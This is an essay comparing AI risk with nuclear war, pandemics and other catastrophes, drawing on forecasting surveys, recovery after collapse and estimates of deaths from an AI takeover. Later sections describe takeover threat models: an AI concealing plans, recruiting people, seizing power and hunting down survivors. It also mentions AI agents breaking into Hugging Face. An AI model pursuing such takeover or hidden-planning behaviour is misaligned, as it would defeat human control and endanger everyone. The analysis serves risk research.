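Some who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that the other dangers were substantial by themselves. Part of this disagreement is only about how to count catastrophes in which AI is used but isn't the cause, as radios are used in every modern war but are rarely the cause.

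An estimate of the risk from AI can double depending on which dangers it includes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* considers what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) arrives by 2070. It estimates about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of such AI, and about another 6% from other dangers related to it, such as those it makes worse, for a total of about 12%.

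A race to deploy unsafe AI causes the same confusion. Suppose three competing companies each release a system they suspect is dangerous, and one of the systems kills a billion people. This is both a collective error and an AI disaster, so the deaths could be counted as evidence that human folly is the greatest danger or that AI is.

A reasonable rule is to count a catastrophe as AI risk if it would not have happened without the AI system, and as background risk if it would have happened anyway at about the same time. The rule assumes that without the system, people would have used a substitute, such as older software or more staff, and everything else would have been the same. A catastrophe that fits the rule counts as AI risk however badly people behaved. The deaths from the three companies' race therefore count as AI risk, because without the systems the companies would have had nothing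 dangerous to release.

A nuclear war could count as either background risk or AI risk. Suppose a faulty radar shows missiles that don't exist, an AI program summarises the radar report correctly and a president orders a launch. The war counts as background risk if officers would have passed on the same false report without the program. It would be AI risk if the radar had been working and the program's summary had included missiles the radar never detected.

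An engineered pandemic is harder to classify, because AI may only have made the attackers more likely to succeed. If their chance of success was p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, AI's share of the risk is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If AI helped the attackers as much as it helped novices with a typical task in the laboratory trial, making success 1.4 times as likely, its share would be about 30%. The share would be 62% at the top of the trial's plausible range and negative at the bottom, where AI would have hindered the attackers. Using the experts' jump from 0.3% to 1.5%, the share would be 80%.

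When several AI systems are involved, the rule should be to remove all of them at once. If two rival armies each have a program that would have started the same war, removing only one program would not prevent the war, so testing them one at a time would wrongly count neither as a cause.

The rule also doesn't determine who is to blame. The directors of the three companies would be as guilty as if they had knowingly sold poison. A treaty between their governments might have been as effective as safer AI in saving the billion people.

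The rule counts catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, and slower progress could prevent only some of them. If terrorists caused a pandemic with the help of a chatbot from 2026, the rule would count the pandemic as AI risk, but slowing AI down in 2027 would come too late to prevent it because the chatbot would already exist. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, nobody could take back all the copies.

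A fair count would also credit AI with the catastrophes it prevents, which are much harder to see. If an AI program detects an unfamiliar virus in a city's wastewater and doctors stop the outbreak after forty cases, nobody will know whether the virus would have killed four hundred people or a billion.

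## How likely the risks are, compared with AI

Estimates of these dangers differ by factors of ten or more. The best-known are Ord's, from *The Precipice*, for the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, with AI the largest danger at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics next at 1 in 30. He also gave 1 in 30 to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes dystopian regimes and nanotechnology. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each got 1 in 1,000. He gave 1 in 10,000 to natural pandemics, and the same to all other natural dangers combined.

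In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected a much larger set of estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. From June to October they made forecasts and argued about them in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, so they rewarded people who best predicted what the other participants would say. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

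The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table shows the tournament's median answers beside Ord's estimates and the results of a 2026 survey.

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Time span | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17% |
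| 2022 | Superforecasters | Catastrophe | To 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 2022 | Experts | Catastrophe | To 2100 | 12% | 8% | – | 20% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2022 | Experts | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | – | – | – | 25% |

The experts' figures for AI come from AI specialists, and those for nuclear war come from nuclear specialists. The medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes combined, because a different person may give the middle answer to each question.

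Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated how likely different risks are to be the cause if a global catastrophe happens. In July 2023 they gave AI a 41% chance, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change 5% and nanotechnology 3%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023). These add up to 109% because each cause had its own question and its own group of forecasters.

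The 25% in the last row of the table comes from a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who were attending a summit on existential risk. They estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their mean estimate was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers didn't ask about separate causes, so we don't know how much of the 25% is AI risk. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely.

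The guests at this summit were there because they work on such dangers, and people rarely make a career of a danger they think is negligible. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is, though it is good evidence of how worried this community is. It is also a poor guide to a slow-AI world, because the median respondent expected a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate more than 90% of jobs would exist by 2033.

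### How the AI forecasts have fared

Estimates of AI risk from before about 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. Hadshar, who summarized the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists several. In an informal 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Metaculus users gave a 1.9% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100.

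The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, judging by the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with results on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

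The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to about $4 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. They also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

Being wrong about the speed of AI progress doesn't make the superforecasters wrong about its dangers. Their low estimate of AI risk did depend partly on expecting slow progress, since they gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. The same people had earlier given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Faster progress would therefore raise their estimate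 more than fourfold, though the comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause. Even the higher figure is half of what the AI experts in that survey had said without assuming AGI.

The early results don't show which group's forecasts for 2100 to trust, either. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate participants were about as worried about long-term risks as the others.

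### Adjusting the estimates for slow AI

None of the figures in the table directly answers how AI would compare with other dangers in a slow-AI world. An estimate of AI risk this century is an average over many possible futures, and in some of them advanced AI never arrives. If a is the chance that it arrives within the period, c is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and r is the chance that weaker AI causes one if it doesn't arrive, then the estimate is

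a × c + (1 − a) × r

For example, Ord's 10% would follow from a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives, an 18% risk if it does and a 2% risk if it doesn't. On those numbers, 10% would be much too low for a world with advanced AI and five times too high for a world without it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this step explicit in an estimate that Hadshar cites. He began with a 65% chance that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI with the abilities needed to seize power. He then multiplied by 80% for strong incentives to build it, 40% for safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% for some of these systems seeking power in ways that do more than about a trillion dollars of damage:

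0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 13.5%

If the technology doesn't become possible by 2070, the first number is zero and so is the result.

Applying this to the other estimates requires a value for r, the risk from weaker AI. The best available clue is the 2026 survey of experts, in which the median answers for AI's share of this century's catastrophic risk were 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These shares make AI risk about twice as large as all other risk with rapid progress, and about 0.43 times as large with slow progress. If the other risks stay the same, slow progress cuts AI risk to about a fifth of its level under rapid progress.

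A fifth is only a rough guess. Published estimates already average over fast and slow progress, so cutting them to a fifth may be too much. But slow progress in the survey doesn't rule out advanced AI later in the century, so the cut may instead be too small. The superforecasters' answers for 2030 suggest a larger cut. They thought AGI by then was very unlikely, so their 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 mostly reflects weaker systems. If that risk continued at the same yearly rate until 2100, it would total about 0.1%, or a twentieth of their published figure.

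We can then cut the AI estimate to a fifth, leave the others unchanged, and recalculate each danger's share of the sum. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to 9%. With AI at 10%, the sum is 19% and AI's share is 53%. With AI at 2%, the sum is 11% and AI's share is 18%. The same cut lowers the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe from 2.13% to 0.43%. Their other estimates stay at 4% for nuclear war, 1% for natural pathogens, 0.8% for engineered pathogens, and 0.05% for dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes.

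| Share of the listed risk | Ord, as published | Ord, slow AI | Superforecasters, as published | Superforecasters, slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 53% | 18% | 27% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 18% | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.9% | 50% | 64% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.1% | 0.1% | 13% | 16% |
| Everything else | 29% | 51% | 1% | 1% |

In Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics replace AI as the largest named danger, but half of the remaining risk comes from "everything else", which is mostly his two catch-all entries. In the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war was already the largest danger, and it becomes about two thirds of the total. The two columns measure different things, since Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe and the superforecasters estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die.

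The superforecasters' figures for extinction are a closer match to Ord's. Cutting their AI risk to a fifth lowers it from 0.38% to 0.076%, almost the same as the 0.074% for nuclear war. If the AI risk actually falls to a twentieth, nuclear war is about four times as likely as AI to cause extinction. If it falls only to a half, AI is still much more likely to do so than nuclear war.

The calculation so far assumes that slow AI leaves exposure to the other dangers unchanged, which probably understates the risk in a slow-AI world. If an aligned superintelligence could end the other dangers, as McAleese expects, then people who think one might arrive this century should already have lowered their estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives this century, on average halfway through, and that it ends exposure to everything else. Exposure then lasts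 100 years in half of all futures and an average of 50 years in the other half, or 75 years overall. If advanced AI doesn't arrive this century, exposure lasts the full 100 years, which is a third longer.

This would raise Ord's risk from sources other than AI from about 9% to 12%. It is unclear whether Ord made any such allowance, so this is an upper limit on the adjustment, not a correction of his figures. It hardly changes the shares, because it raises every entry except AI by the same proportion. AI's share would fall from 18% to about 14%.

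Slow progress could also mean that advanced AI is more than a century away. If Ord's non-AI risks stayed at the same rate for two centuries, they would add up to about 17%, the same as his total for one century with AI included. But he doesn't expect the rate to stay the same.

Slower AI progress may only postpone the risk from AI to a later century. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and 0.1% respectively. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried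 group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes include some short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. Even so, much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

### What has changed since 2020

Ord reviewed his estimates in a talk in February 2024. He didn't publish new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics and AI there had been many changes but no clear direction overall.

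Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that a war between great powers seemed almost unthinkable in the 2020s. By 2024 he thought the situation was much worse than anyone had anticipated.

He thought the shift to language models had mixed effects on the risk from AI. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and learned nothing about human values, while language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people approve of and condemn. He said the difficulty was now making them care about ethics rather than teaching it to them. He also noted that language models are agents only if someone builds them into agents. That was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now, because AI companies have since built many such agents, including those that broke into Hugging Face.

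He thought the race between the largest technology companies was a change for the worse, and the new attention from governments was a change for the better.

These updates barely affect the calculation for slow AI. If Ord's estimate for nuclear war doubled to 0.2%, nuclear war would still account for less than 2% of the risk in a slow-AI world. The estimate would have to rise more than thirtyfold from its original 0.1% to exceed his estimate for engineered pandemics.

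### Reasons to distrust the numbers

The most basic criticism is that nobody has a track record on this kind of question. A weather forecaster can check hundreds of predictions a year against how often it rained, but no one can do that for human extinction. On the tournament's short-term questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Many of those questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, but it still gives little reason for confidence in their forecasts for 2100.

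People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities, and Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit them reliably. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the effect would have been smaller in the tournament, because experts had already considered the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If answering in odds had lowered the tournament's estimates by a factor of only a thousand, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI could have been about 0.0004%.

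This kind of problem would probably distort all the small estimates together, so it affects comparisons between dangers less than it affects the estimates themselves. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is rather than from knowledge of any one danger.

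The estimates also depend on which experts took part. About 42% of those in the tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have worried about AI and engineered pandemics for years. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the less worried may have lost interest sooner. But people who have studied a danger closely may have good reasons to worry about it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

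Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is particularly hard to defend. It is about 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction and more than three times the experts'. His estimate covers all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, and a period 20 years longer. These differences would explain the 330-fold gap only if permanent collapse were hundreds of times as likely as extinction.

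One sceptical calculation produces a lower estimate still. It multiplies a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of killing everyone is biologically possible, a 10% chance that people could make it within a century, a 20% chance that someone makes and releases it, a 10% chance that public health measures fail in every major country, and a 10% chance that medicine fails too. The result is 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

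Multiplying small probabilities like this can easily make a risk look too small. For example, if a release overwhelmed public health measures everywhere, medicine would be much more likely to fail too, so the last factor should probably be higher than 10%. The calculation also ignores civilisational collapse. And if there is even a 10% chance that the sceptic has misunderstood the problem and Ord is right, the weighted average of the two views is 0.3%, which is proportionally far closer to Ord's figure than to the sceptic's. Still, 1 in 30 seems too high, because killing everyone is so much harder than killing millions.

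The comparison with slow AI depends on Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. If the true risk were a tenth of that estimate and his other estimates were right, AI would again be the largest named danger even in a slow-AI world, with about a quarter of the total risk. A critic who lowers the pandemic estimate should also ask whether the AI estimate is too high. The sceptical calculation also uses a lower figure for AI, 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's.

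The entry for unforeseen dangers is stranger, because no one can study a danger they haven't thought of. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA was surprised that Ord rated the risk from unforeseen dangers about 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, and the risk from "other" human-made dangers, as a group, about 20 times as high. MichaelA also doubted that environmental damage such as resource shortages was as dangerous as nuclear war.

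History offers some support for a large entry for unforeseen risks. Someone who listed the main threats to humanity in 1925 would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, which are now the top three. The superforecasters also seem to have left room for surprises. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction from each separate cause add up to 0.47%, while their estimate for all causes together is 1%. Taken literally, these medians imply that more than half of the risk comes from something not on the list, but the gap could equally arise because people don't add small probabilities consistently.

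Slow AI progress might make unforeseen dangers rarer, since AI would speed up the discovery of other technologies. If it halved the risk in both of Ord's catch-all categories, engineered pandemics would account for 40% of the remaining risk and AI for 24%.

Ord's AI entry is also ambiguous. MichaelA points out that "unaligned" AI might mean a system that pursues its own goals, one that tries to obey but makes a terrible mistake, or one that faithfully serves a tyrant. It could also include AI that destabilises nuclear deterrence without pursuing any goal. Slow AI progress would remove most of the danger from a system that outwits humanity, but much less of the danger from mistakes or misuse. If mistakes and misuse made up much of Ord's 10%, AI's share of the risk would stay higher than the calculation suggests.

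MichaelA was also struck by Ord's claim that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 3, which seems remarkably precise for such a subject. Even an error of that size could change the order of the risks. If Ord's figure for engineered pandemics were three times too high, the corrected figure would be 1.1%, below the 2% for AI in a slow-AI world.

### Which rankings hold up

In every published set of estimates, AI is the named danger most likely to cause extinction or an existential catastrophe. Mandel points out that both the superforecasters and the experts put the risk from AI a little over five times as high as the risk from nuclear war, although the experts' estimates for both were about seven times higher. This agreement is weaker evidence if the participants had absorbed the same arguments, but the superforecasters were largely unconvinced by those arguments and still ranked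 AI first.

Asteroids, volcanoes and similar natural dangers are very unlikely to cause extinction in all the estimates that include them. This low ranking has the best evidence behind it, because humanity's long survival limits how large such risks can be. But superforecasters gave natural disease a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, slightly more than they gave engineered pathogens. The biology experts almost agreed with them here, giving natural disease a 0.85% chance, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

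Superforecasters and experts disagreed about which danger is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to do this, while the experts thought AI was one and a half times as likely as nuclear war. Metaculus users also ranked AI first, but by a smaller margin.

Estimates differ even more on whether nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is the greater risk. Ord considers an engineered pandemic 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The experts considered it about twice as likely to cause extinction, while superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to do so. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major source of disagreement about extinction, so better research on soot and harvests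 might reduce that disagreement.

If slow progress cuts AI risk to a fifth of these estimates, AI loses its lead in most of the rankings. It falls below engineered pandemics in Ord's estimates and in the experts' estimates of extinction, and well below nuclear war in both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. In the superforecasters' estimates of extinction, it stays about level with the highest other risk. In the experts' estimates, nuclear war becomes the more likely catastrophe if AI risk falls by more than a third, and engineered pathogens become the more likely cause of extinction if it falls by more than two thirds. AI risk would probably fall by more than two thirds in a world where advanced AI doesn't arrive this century.

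## How bad the outcomes are, compared with AI

Equally likely catastrophes can differ enormously in severity, and people who compare them often measure different things. Many people in the AI industry give a "p(doom)", a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some of them mean human extinction, while others include lesser outcomes, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

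### Deaths, recovery and control

Severity has at least three measures: how many people die, whether civilisation recovers, and whether people keep control of their future. A disaster can be terrible on one measure and mild on another. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, but the survivors kept their kingdoms and universities, and in most places the population recovered within two or three centuries. India in 1901 had about 294 million people, seven times as many as Britain, but Britain governed it until Indians regained control in 1947.

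Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people could permanently lose all influence over the long-term future while surviving and even prospering. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself cause this loss. A government that lets an AI system set interest rates still has control if it can realistically take the job back.

| Outcome | Deaths | Does civilisation recover? | Do people control their future? |
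|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | 800 million | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Large nuclear war followed by famine | Possibly billions | Probably | Yes, unless a lasting tyranny follows |
| AI takeover that spares people | Few | It may never collapse | No |
| Extinction | Everyone | No | No |

People disagree about how bad a loss of control would be by itself. If the AI systems in charge respected what people wanted, most people might live better than they do now. But people could do nothing about it if the systems later began to treat them badly.

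### Parfit's comparison

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction, but he thought the second difference was very much greater.

Parfit's reason is that extinction also prevents everything that would have come later. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because with today's population of about 8 billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and extinction adds only 80 million. But the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 100 million births a year,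 killing the last 80 million people would prevent 100 trillion lives.

Parfit thought this should persuade utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. He thought it should also persuade people who care most about science, the arts and moral progress, because the greatest achievements in all three may be far in the future. So the argument doesn't depend on the view that having more people is always better.

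In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question in which the catastrophe killed 80% of humanity instead of 99%. Only about a quarter thought the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and that catastrophe. When the researchers told people that humanity would have a very good future if it survived, about three quarters thought so. Much of the disagreement with Parfit may therefore come from not thinking about the distant future, or from doubting that it will be good.

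But some people understand the argument and reject it. On one common view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. A war that kills 99% of people would then be almost as bad as one that kills everyone. Even on this view, extinction can harm people now alive in ways other than killing them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to people who knew that no generation would follow them.

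The number of future lives is also uncertain. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years rather than a million, and extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives rather than 100 trillion. That is still over a thousand times the number lost when the last 80 million people die. Someone who expects future lives to contain more suffering than happiness would draw the opposite conclusion, because they would consider a longer future worse.

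Parfit's comparison also depends on whether the survivors of the 99% war would recover. If they have a chance q of never recovering, the war destroys a share q of the expected future, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining 1 − q. When the future matters most, killing the survivors is the greater loss only if they were more likely than not to recover.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

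No university has a department for studying what would happen after a collapse of civilisation, according to 80,000 Hours, and governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which they probably no longer exist. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. In 2020 she estimated how likely a collapse would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines a collapse as industrial farming, power, transport and the other critical systems almost entirely stopping everywhere for more than six months.

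| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, a worse nuclear winter | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez thinks the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not. She thinks a population needs only 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex, to keep the genetic diversity for repopulating the Earth. Even a smaller group might survive. The world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly, although some inherited diseases are more common among them.

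Survivors would probably live in many separate groups, and every group would have to fail. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but it is hard to believe that so large a group would have a 99% chance of leaving nobody alive.

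Rodriguez acknowledges that this calculation fails if one cause can destroy many groups at once. If there is a 5% chance of a disease or a change in the climate that no group can survive, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Her other main worry is that frightened survivors might avoid each other, which might leave each group too small to last.

Food would be less of a problem at first, because people would have leftover supplies. Even after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, Rodriguez expects these to keep a reduced number of survivors alive for between a year and a decade, giving them time to learn to farm and fish. There is good reason to doubt that city dwellers would learn fast enough. In the 1840s more than 100 British sailors on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for generations. But between one and two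 billion people are subsistence farmers. If a tenth of the farmers who survived a catastrophe could keep farming, there would be tens of millions of people who already had the skills.

Survivors would inherit far more than the first farmers had. They would find steel in every ruined city and chemistry textbooks in thousands of libraries. But books leave out much of what skilled workers know. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a substance used in its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and most of the staff who knew it had left. Engineers took years to relearn it, even with the support of a modern economy.

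A common reason for pessimism is that people have already used up much of the most accessible coal and oil. Oil would be hard to get without modern drilling, but coal looks less worrying because about a trillion tonnes of reserves remain. Britain mined about six tonnes per person in 1900, and at that rate 80 million survivors would need 480 million tonnes a year. If they could reach only a tenth of the reserves with simple tools, the coal would last about 200 years. They could also build water mills, and smelt iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian companies still do.

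Many societies have recovered from collapse, but there is no close precedent for recovering from a worldwide one. When the palace societies of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about 400 years, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no healthier neighbour to learn from. But people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and writing in at least three, so survivors could probably reinvent both. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, perhaps because it needed unusual luck, or perhaps only because it spread too quickly for anyone else to start their own.

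Avoiding extinction for a generation also falls far short of recovering. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), call it an open question how likely a collapse is to be permanent. A society weakened by one disaster might succumb to another that a healthy society could have prevented. They compare this to the worst accident in aviation history. After a terrorist attack closed one airport, planes crowded into another and had to taxi along its runway, where two of them collided.

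The case against quick extinction is therefore fairly strong unless a catastrophe leaves fewer than about 100,000 people. It also seems more likely than not that survivors would eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation, though the case for this is weaker. It is harder to say whether that civilisation would be free.

### What a capable adversary changes

Most of the reasons for optimism about recovery assume that nobody is trying to prevent it. A bomb or a virus can't seek out the people it missed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a danger in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an adversary can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. It could be a human group, but AI systems might be more capable and might not depend on people for their own survival.

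They write the probability that a danger causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Suppose c × g is 5% for nuclear war and 0.5% for AI takeover. If e is 0.1% for the war and 25% for the takeover, the chance of extinction is 0.005% from the war and 0.125% from the takeover, or 25 times as high, even though the war is ten times as likely.

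The conquest of the Americas is the nearest historical parallel. Disease, war and forced labour killed perhaps 90% of the people there in the century or so after 1492. The survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions, but in most places they never regained control, because the conquerors stayed.

An adversary would still find it very hard to kill everyone. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer led a team that began with the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. He describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the Earth uninhabitable. But the team found that engineered pathogens could plausibly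 cause extinction, as could making much stronger greenhouse gases on a large scale.

None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, and be able to recruit people, hide its plans, and keep running without people. After a pandemic, it would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer therefore supports the claim that a capable adversary is more dangerous than a pathogen by itself, but doubts that such an adversary could easily kill everyone.

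The team assumed that AI would start with limited power and have to plan an attack. If AI systems already controlled the world, they could kill everyone without aiming to, as builders destroy an ants' nest when they lay a road. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that a system need not be hostile to be dangerous. But they insist that anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction must explain why people couldn't intervene, adapt or survive somewhere, and that evidence that AI could cause great harm doesn't show this.

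### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Some people who worry about AI disagree with him and expect a takeover to kill everyone.

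His definitions affect the numbers. A takeover means AI systems seize effectively all power. Deaths include cases where an AI changes people so drastically without their consent that they are effectively different people, for example by rewiring everyone's brains to approve of it.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth unliveable | 25% | 15% |
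| An AI that has harming people as a goal | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure given | 5% |

The 5% applies only if industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about 4 billion people. That would be comparable to the worst famine estimates for a nuclear war.

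His main reason for expecting survivors is that sparing people would cost a powerful AI very little. He thinks it would delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, at a cost of less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has some such motive, either because it cares a little or because others reward it for sparing people. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, perhaps because rival AI systems are racing each other:

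0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

A slight preference would protect people only from being killed as a side effect, and it could leave them in shelters on a ruined planet. It would also do little to prevent killing that helped the AI seize power.

One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach might still be a galaxy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends all his money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people might always prefer another galaxy to sparing them. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a galaxy to spare them, and that even people who try to maximise happiness probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one. His critics answer that human motives may be a poor guide to an AI's.

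Another reader accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance that the AI cares about people at all at no more than 10 to 15%. Extinction would then be the most likely outcome on Greenblatt's premises, since he agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would kill them. The estimate therefore depends largely on the motives of systems that don't yet exist. Opinion was similarly divided on another post. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI would have little reason to leave clever antagonists behind it, while one reader thought the chance that a takeover kills billions was nearer 50% than 99%.

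An average death toll of half of all people may also be far from most of the possible outcomes. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and an AI that could defeat them might have little reason to stop halfway. The outcomes could cluster near the extremes, with either few deaths or almost no survivors. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would be more likely to kill a large share of people, because people would pose a greater threat to it. If so, slow progress could make a successful takeover less likely but deadlier.

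Under Greenblatt's definition, a takeover gives AI systems effectively all power even if it kills nobody, and he expects the future to be much worse as a result.

### A worked comparison

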